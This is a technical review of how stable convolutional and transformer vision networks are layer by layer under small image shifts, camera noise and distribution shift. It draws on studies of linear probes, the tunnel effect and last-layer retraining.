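Human faces appear in 17% of ImageNet photographs, so a person at a desk can be an unfamiliar scene for the class units but still contain a very familiar part for the face channel. If networks respond most steadily to what was common in their training images, the face channel should stay steady while the class scores fluctuate.

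Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that stability does depend on how closely an image resembles the training images. They shifted or resized 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel, which people can't notice, and counted how often the most probable class changed in several later networks, including VGG16 and ResNet-50. When they cropped a photograph much as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the class changed for 5% to 14% of images. When they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the class changed for up to about 30%.

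The smaller pictures were less like the training images, and the researchers checked whether this was the reason. They enlarged the embedded picture step by step, and the rate fell to about 10% when the picture reached roughly the network's standard input size. They also measured how typical each image was by averaging the similarity between its ResNet-50 features and those of its ten closest training images. With ordinary crops, the chance of a changed class was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical ones. Three networks showed nearly the same pattern.

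Close scores explain some of this, because networks are also less confident about unusual images. But Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top class's probability changed, which is less sensitive to close scores because a narrow lead can reverse with hardly any change in probability. That measure showed the same dependence on typicality.

Training on more varied images makes a network more stable, but mainly for the range of changes it was trained on. Azulay and Weiss found this when they trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 images that they randomly shrank and moved, or enlarged and cropped.

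This is the best evidence for the explanation based on absent classes, but it still requires extrapolation. Even the least typical images came from ImageNet and showed something from its classes. The disturbance was a shift rather than camera noise. The typicality test measured only the output, so it doesn't show whether fc6 or fc7 becomes unstable on unfamiliar scenes while a part detector in the same network stays steady.

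### Which layers are the lower ones

By "lower layers", Yosinski and colleagues meant those before fc6, especially conv5. Their claim about these layers is therefore compatible with Zeiler and Fergus's finding that shifting a photograph changed layer 1 far more than layer 7. Zeiler and Fergus plotted only those two layers, so their result doesn't show whether layer 5 is steadier than layer 7.

A shift also changes an early layer's output simply because it moves the features. Suppose a filter detects an edge at the second of four positions, giving (0, 1, 0, 0). If the image moves so that the edge is at the third position, the output becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The filter has detected the same edge with the same strength, but the relative change is √2, or 141%. Layer 7 has no positions, so its output doesn't have to change in this way. Camera noise would change such a filter's output much less because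 it doesn't move the edge.

The photographs also showed familiar objects, and training has made the later layers insensitive to small shifts and changes of scale in such objects. So layer 1 can change most when the image moves, even though fc6 and fc7 can change noticeably when the camera is noisy and the scene is unfamiliar.

#### Shifts and skipped positions

Azulay and Weiss compared more layers in three networks by training a new classifier on the output of each and shifting the input by one pixel. The most probable class changed less than 5% of the time with classifiers on early layers, and it changed more often with classifiers on deeper layers.

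This seems to support the claim that lower layers are more robust, but it does not place the boundary between conv5 and fc6, where Yosinski and colleagues saw it. The increase happened largely within the convolutional layers. Two of the networks tested, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2, average their last convolutional maps over all positions before classifying, so they have no layers like fc6 and fc7. By depth, conv5 would belong with the less stable layers.

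Azulay and Weiss propose that the fluctuation comes from *subsampling*, in which a layer computes or keeps values only at every second or fourth position. Suppose a detector responds only when a part is exactly at the centre of its window. If the network keeps every second position, the detector responds when the part falls on one of these but not when it is one pixel away. In the webcam network, neighbouring conv5 values are 16 pixels apart, so only one in 256 possible image shifts moves the map without changing its values, except at the edges.

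A detector with a broader response avoids most of this problem. Suppose the response at five neighbouring positions is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, and both add up to 8. A face covers a large area and could activate a conv5 channel at several neighbouring positions, which may be why the channel seemed steady as people moved. In one example from Azulay and Weiss, the total of VGG16's blurred response in its last convolutional layer also stayed roughly constant as an object moved, while the totals of the two newer networks' sharper responses did not.

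Rectification can undo this protection. For example, a threshold of 5 would remove both values in 4, 4 but keep the 6 in 1, 6, 1. Networks that blur their maps before subsampling are therefore only somewhat more stable. In the test with small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed their top class about 15% of the time.

Subsampling helps explain how a detector behaves when someone moves, but it explains less about a still scene with camera noise, because the parts stay where they are.

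### Neighbouring video frames

Real video contains both movement and noise. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues tested 45 classifiers on 3,139 short video sequences. Each sequence had a central frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames within about 0.3 seconds of it. People checked that the neighbours looked similar to the central frame and still showed the labelled object.

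The median drop in accuracy from the central frames to the worst frame of each sequence was 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5% on the first set and from 57.0% to 43.8% on the second.

A worst-frame score makes rare errors look common. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of failing on each of 20 frames, it would fail on at least one frame in 18% of sequences. Errors on real frames are not independent, but a 15-point drop still does not mean that the classifier gets 15% of neighbouring frames wrong. An earlier study that Shankar and colleagues cite found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers over the same interval, though it did not check whether the frames were similar.

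Noise was probably not the main cause of these errors. Networks trained on images with added noise, blur, changed contrast or compression artefacts still lost 15.6 and 16.6 points. Programs that locate objects had a similar problem. One that used a ResNet-50 to extract features lost 14.0 points of average precision on the worst frames when it had to find and name the objects, and 12.4 when it only had to find them, so the instability is not confined to choosing between similar classes.

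All of these videos showed objects from known classes. They confirm that a classifier's output can change between frames that look the same to people, which is a broader problem than Yosinski and colleagues described. But without activations from inside the networks, we can't tell whether the part detectors were steadier than the output.

### Newer networks

Newer networks are more stable under small shifts but not immune to them. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop taken from a photograph by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. Besides the label, they checked the network's final features by finding the most similar of about 1,300 images from the same class, before and after the shift:

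| Network | Same label after the shift | Same closest image after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 97.9% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 97.6% | 84.8% |

If two of the 1,300 images are almost equally similar, a tiny change in the features can change which one is closest. The most probable class can change for the same reason. The features may therefore only seem less stable than the labels that depend on them. Measuring the relative change in the features themselves would avoid this problem.

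A network's design still affects how stable its label is when the image shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small vision transformer on random shifts in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. The transformer gave the same label after 83.7% of the shifts. A version redesigned to avoid the errors that subsampling causes did so after 99.2%, with nearly the same accuracy, so most of the original's instability was avoidable.

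Models that answer questions about images have similar failures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. For any single shift, the rates were 8% and 7%. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed a smaller model's answer about whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. The probabilities swung widely, so the answer didn't change because the scores were close.

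Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, also looked at the final layer. Small shifts changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 6.2% of the time, and 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer. On average, a shift moved the final-layer features they examined by only 4.1% of the typical distance between unrelated images, but the amount varied widely, so a few shifts may have moved them much further. The larger Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate, but across all the disturbances tested it changed its answer for 47.6% of images, compared with 37.6% for the smaller model.

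These models also process a question, so a change in the answer can come from their language component. Wani and colleagues did not compare layers, and neither they nor Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether detectors for parts stay steady when the answer changes.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured relative change layer by layer on scenes without known objects, or in AlexNet under camera noise, so the webcam observation still lacks a direct test.

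To test this, a fixed camera could record two still scenes, one of a person and the other of the same person holding a volleyball, which is an ImageNet class. One would then compute the relative change between frames for the pixels and every layer, and compare conv5_151 with randomly chosen conv5 channels and the fc6 unit that best tracks faces. It would also help to divide each layer's fluctuation by its typical difference between unrelated scenes, as Wani and colleagues did, because a layer whose values hardly differ from scene to scene could have a small relative change and still be unreliable.

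The explanations predict different results. If close scores are the only cause, adding the volleyball should steady the probabilities but leave the relative change in fc6, fc7 and the fc8 scores about the same. If the absence of known classes matters, the volleyball should steady these layers too. If the contrast comes from the researchers' choice of channel, conv5 as a whole should fluctuate about as much as fc6 in both scenes.

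## Whether intermediate layers hold up better on unfamiliar images

So far, "robust" has meant that an activation stays steady when noise changes the pixels. It can also mean that the right answer is still readable from a layer when the images differ from the training images. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*.

How much a layer's activations change doesn't determine whether they still distinguish faces from everything else. Suppose a face channel gives 10 for faces and 0 for everything else, and fog lowers the 10 to 4. The activation has changed by 60%, but a threshold of 2 still separates faces from the rest. If another channel gives 5.1 for faces and 5.0 for everything else, a 3% change can leave it unable to distinguish faces.

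To test whether the correct label can still be predicted from a layer's output, researchers usually freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on that output. The probe's accuracy shows how well a simple classifier can predict the label from that layer, whether or not the network's later layers use the same information.

### Features that transfer to new classes

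Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used a related method to test how useful each layer is for new classes. They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained Caffe's version of AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new layers above them on B. The copied features are *general* if the new network does as well on B as one trained entirely on B, and may be *specific* to A if it does worse.

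But a loss can also occur because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may not work as well with the frozen ones as the original upper layers did. To measure this effect, the researchers also copied the first n layers of the network for B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again. Here the copied features suit the task, so any loss must come from splitting the network.

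A network trained entirely on one half classified 62.5% of its test images correctly. Freezing the first one or two layers barely changed this accuracy, whichever half they came from. In the control networks, accuracy fell when the split came in the middle, especially after layer 4 or 5, but nearly recovered when it came after layer 6 or 7. With layers from the other half, accuracy fell slightly at layer 3 and more from layer 4 onward. Splitting the network therefore caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features specific to the other classes caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

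Without the control, conv5 would have looked much more specialised than it is. Features become clearly more specific at fc6, which is also the boundary between steady and fluctuating layers in the webcam study.

The two halves were similar, however. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats and their wild relatives, so each half had about six or seven, and a cat-face detector learned from one half would help with the other. When the researchers instead put the 551 classes of man-made things in one half and the 449 classes of natural things in the other, accuracy with all seven layers copied was 25 points below normal, compared with 8 points below for random halves. Even these features were better than untrained ones, since accuracy was close to chance when the first three or more layers had random weights.

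All of these images were ordinary ImageNet photographs. The experiment shows how well features transfer to new classes, but not how well they work for familiar classes in fog, in drawings or against unusual backgrounds.

### Probes on shifted images

Uselis and Oh (2025) tested these kinds of shift directly in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* ("OOD" means "out of distribution"). They trained linear probes on each layer of frozen networks and compared the best intermediate layer with the penultimate layer, whose output the network's own classifier uses.

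Their first comparison gave the probes many shifted examples to train on. It covered six datasets, including these four:

- CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, and the task is to tell whether a digit is 5 or higher. In the original training images, the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. In the shifted images, the colour is no help.
- CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain small photographs with strong noise, blur, fog and other disturbances.
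- MultiCelebA contains photographs of celebrities in which several misleading features tend to accompany the label. The score is the *worst-group accuracy*, meaning the accuracy on whichever group of images the classifier handles worst.

The table shows how many percentage points the best intermediate layer gained over the penultimate one on these four:

| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
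| CMNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | not given |

For this comparison, Uselis and Oh chose the layer that scored best on the test images. This favours the intermediate layers, which had several chances at a lucky score. Luck is unlikely to explain 16.8 points, but it could explain much of the smaller differences. In another comparison, they chose the layer without using the test images, and the gain on MultiCelebA was 3.2 points.

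Intermediate layers had a larger advantage when shifted examples were scarce. With at most 3% of the examples, the gain was 27.0 points on MultiCelebA. It was 3.4 points on CelebA, a simpler version of the task, and 5.7 points on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird.

#### Training without shifted examples

In a harder test, the probes trained only on the network's original training images. Uselis and Oh still used some shifted images to choose the layer and settings, so the method was not entirely without knowledge of the shift. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of ResNets in this test with the results of training on shifted examples:

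| Dataset | Penultimate layer, original images | Best earlier layer, original images | Penultimate layer, shifted images | Best earlier layer, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

The earlier layers have a large advantage when the probes are trained on the original images and a small one when they are trained on shifted images. On CelebA, for example, a probe on the penultimate layer reached 88.6% when trained on shifted images but 56.0% when trained on the original images. Most of this gap therefore came from how the probe weighted the features rather than from missing information.

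The differences were smaller on the corrupted photographs. Without shifted training examples, the best layer beat the last one by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10C, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100C, it beat the last layer by 3 points in a ResNet-18 and 1 point in a vision transformer.

The most relevant results for the face channel come from networks trained on ImageNet, which Uselis and Oh tested on four sets of unusual images. The average gain from using an earlier layer was about 2 points on silhouettes and on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It was 0.91 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and 0.34 on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as art. Because the sets were small, they again used the test images to choose the layer. These results are weak evidence that earlier layers of ImageNet networks hold up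 better.

#### Which layer was best

Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet. They found that layer 7 consistently did better than layer 8, the penultimate layer. On Waterbirds, layer 7 reached 86.7% without shifted training examples, compared with 79.4% for layer 8. With shifted examples the two were almost equal, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

In the paper's list of the steps in a ResNet-18, the seventh step produces the last convolutional maps and the eighth averages them over all positions. If the layer numbers follow this list, layers 7 and 8 contain the same channels before and after averaging. A linear probe on the full layer 7 maps can compute the averages, so it can use everything that a probe on layer 8 can use, as well as the positions of the features.

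Positions can't explain all of the results. On CelebA, layer 5 reached 80.6% without shifted training examples. Uselis and Oh report similar findings after controlling for the number of values in each layer.

The comparison was between different stages of a convolutional network and included no layers like fc6 and fc7, so we can't infer from it that conv5 would do better than AlexNet's last three layers. In the ResNets, the layer closest to conv5 in depth often did worse than an earlier one.

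### What the sensitivity score measures

Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate layers do better because the shift changes their features less. To test this, they compared training and test images from the same group g, such as blond men in CelebA. If d(A, B) is the average squared distance between the features of images in A and those in B, the sensitivity of a layer is

s = |1 − d(train_g, test_g) / d(train_g, train_g)|.

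If the average squared distance is 4 between training images of blond men and 6 between those images and the test images, s is 0.5. If both averages are 4, s is zero.

The penultimate layer had much higher scores than the intermediate layers for rare groups, while scores differed less between layers for common groups. This fits the hypothesis, but the formula compares new photographs of blond men with training photographs of blond men. The two sets should look alike and differ mainly in that the network was trained on only one of them. A high score may therefore mean that the network has memorised its few training examples of a rare group and represents new examples differently.

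A low score also doesn't make a layer useful by itself. Raw pixels would probably score near zero, because new photographs of blond men differ from the training photographs about as much as the training photographs differ from each other. But a linear classifier on raw pixels would do badly at most of these tasks.

Uselis and Oh report similar results for noise and other image disturbances, which are closer to the webcam case. But the score measures average distances between sets of images, not how one image's features change from frame to frame, so it can't replace the missing measurement of camera noise.

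### Why later layers could lose information

A classifier can separate its training classes without preserving differences within a class. In *neural collapse*, training moves the last-layer features of all images in a class towards their common average. This makes the classes easy to distinguish but other information about the images hard to recover.

Suppose a network learns to distinguish two dog breeds, and human faces are equally common in photographs of both. One value in an intermediate layer is 5 for the first breed and −5 for the second. Another is 1 if a person's face is visible and −1 if not. If a later layer multiplies the face value by 0.01, the network can still tell the breeds apart perfectly, but the difference between images with and without a face shrinks from 2 to 0.02, so slight noise can hide it.

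Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found this kind of compression over many layers. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached at least 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the remaining layers the *tunnel*. In a 34-layer ResNet, the tunnel began at layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

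To measure compression, they estimated the number of independent directions in which a layer's features vary noticeably, counting a direction if its variance was more than a thousandth of the largest. In the dog example, the variances are 25 and 1 before compression, so both directions count. Afterwards they are 25 and 0.0001, so only the first does. In the tunnel of the VGG network, this count fell to roughly the number of classes.

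Masarczyk and colleagues then took networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of their experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the best results, and probe accuracy fell along with the number of directions. The tunnel layers still helped with the original task, since resetting their weights to their initial values greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

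#### When the tunnel appears

All of these networks were trained on very small images with few classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect also occurs under other conditions. They trained 64 networks and used probes to see how well each layer could support the classification of eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. For each dataset, they calculated

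r = 100 × (accuracy of the penultimate layer) / (accuracy of the best layer).

If the best layer reaches 80% and the penultimate layer 60%, r is 75, because 60 is 75% of 80. Harun and colleagues called an average r below 80 across the eight datasets a strong tunnel. They found one in 39 networks, while only four networks averaged at least 95.

These counts depend heavily on which networks Harun and colleagues chose to train, so they don't show how common tunnels are in practice. Half of the tests used networks trained without *augmentation*, which here means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Comparisons in which only one condition changed are more informative:

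| Condition | Average r | Changed condition | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 35.8 | 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 73.4 |
| No augmentation | 64.3 | Random crops and flips | 78.4 |
| VGG-type network with 17 layers | 69.4 | Same type with 11 layers | 89.2 |

Larger images also weakened the tunnel. More classes helped even when the total number of images stayed the same, while more images per class had a relatively small effect. This makes sense if compression removes features that do not help separate the training classes, because more features are useful when there are more classes.

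Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. This could explain the pattern in Uselis and Oh's results, where the gain for ResNets was largest on CMNIST, which has two classes, smaller on CIFAR-10C, and smaller still on CIFAR-100C. It was also small for the ImageNet networks. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of classes is probably not the only reason.

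AlexNet was trained on the same 1,000 classes, so strong compression before conv5 seems unlikely. Its fully connected layers are harder to judge because Harun and colleagues removed such layers from their VGG networks. The best evidence about fc6 and fc7 is still the 2014 transfer experiment, which showed that their features had become more specific.

#### Compression or specialisation

The two tunnel studies disagree about whether the later layers learn anything specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, saving its layers after each stage. Swapping the tunnels from the two stages did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the tunnel does much the same thing for both tasks.

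Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes. With larger images, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 74.4% to 54.3% when they replaced the first tunnel with the second, so the later layers had learned something that the first task needed. This result agrees better with the 2014 experiment, in which features in the upper layers became specific to their classes. A later layer can discard some differences between images while making others easier to use.

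### When retraining the last layer is enough

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued that the penultimate layer usually still contains what a classifier needs after a distribution shift. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. A ResNet-50 trained on images with this imbalance had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%.

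When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved even more, from 38.4% to 94%. So the networks could recognise the birds, but they gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and retrained only the last one on a small set of images in which the background was no longer a clue.

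The Waterbirds networks had started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without ImageNet weights on an artificial dataset, where each image had a digit 0 or 1 at the top and something harder to recognise below. When the two halves always agreed during training, the network relied on the digit and got every image wrong in at least one of the groups where the halves disagreed. A new classifier on the network's final convolutional features could still recognise the lower half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse with a car or a truck. The final features can therefore lose information when a misleading clue always matches the label in training and is much easier to learn.

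With enough balanced examples, the retrained last layer and the best earlier layer perform almost equally well on Waterbirds. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, they reached 92.9% and 93.0% respectively, each with an uncertainty of about half a point. The gap on CelebA was only 1.1 points.

The real conflict is over CMNIST and MultiCelebA, where earlier layers did better even with many shifted examples. Retraining the last layer is therefore not always enough to recover the best available performance. It can still be enough to match more complicated training methods, which is what Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

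The large gaps without shifted training examples don't contradict their result, because their method requires a balanced set, but they do show how much depends on that set. The gaps may arise because the network has already fitted its rare training images in the last layer. A new classifier trained on the same images would then make few errors on them, so its weights would change little. If earlier layers fit these images less perfectly, the remaining errors could move a probe towards more reliable features. Uselis and Oh also suspect memorisation, but they did not test this explanation separately.

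### Layers and steps within layers in newer networks

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) examined 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets. Each layer of a transformer performs several steps, including one that combines information from different patches and one that applies an activation function similar to rectification. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight steps in every layer, whereas earlier studies had usually probed only each layer's final output.

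The table shows the average accuracy for four networks of the same size, and how much it rose with the best combination of layer and step for each dataset:

| Network | Output of the last layer | Gain from the best layer and step |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 66.0% | +4.4 points |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 78.0% | +2.4 points |
| DINOv3, trained without labels | 79.8% | +1.7 points |
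| AIMv2, trained to predict parts of its input | 79.4% | +1.8 points |

Linear probes often worked best on values from inside the last layer rather than from an earlier layer. Across all networks and datasets, choosing the best layer and using its output achieved 31.9% of the possible gain. Always using the last layer's activation step achieved 41.9%, with no search. This step usually has more values than the layer's output, which may make it easier for a linear probe to separate classes. So a poor result from the last layer's output doesn't prove that the whole layer has lost the information.

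Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or changed contrast. As the disturbance became stronger, the gain from using the best location increased and the best layer moved earlier in the network. This agrees with Uselis and Oh's findings. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the best location by its test accuracy, so the gains are upper limits.

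The advantage varied greatly between networks. On images with changed contrast, motion blur and speckle noise, using the best location instead of the last layer improved the accuracy of the ViT trained with labels by 1.4, 2.7 and 3.5 points. For DINOv3, the gains were only 0.1, 0.0 and 0.5 points, so its last layer was almost as good as the best location.
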